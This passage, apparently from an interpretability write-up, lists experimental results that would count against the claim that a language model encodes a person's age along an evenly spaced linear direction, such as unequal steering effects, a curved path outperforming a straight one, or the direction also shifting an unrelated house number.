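Several results would count against the claim that the model uses an evenly spaced line. If a 20-year push from age 30 matches the prompt well but the same push from 60 acts like five years, the steps are not equal. If the curved path clearly does better than the straight one when the same number of components are replaced, the line is probably bent. If Maria's house number rises along with her age, the direction is not specific to age. If u does no better than the control directions at any layer or token, but changing the age in the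 prompt still changes the answers, the model must be getting the age from somewhere else.
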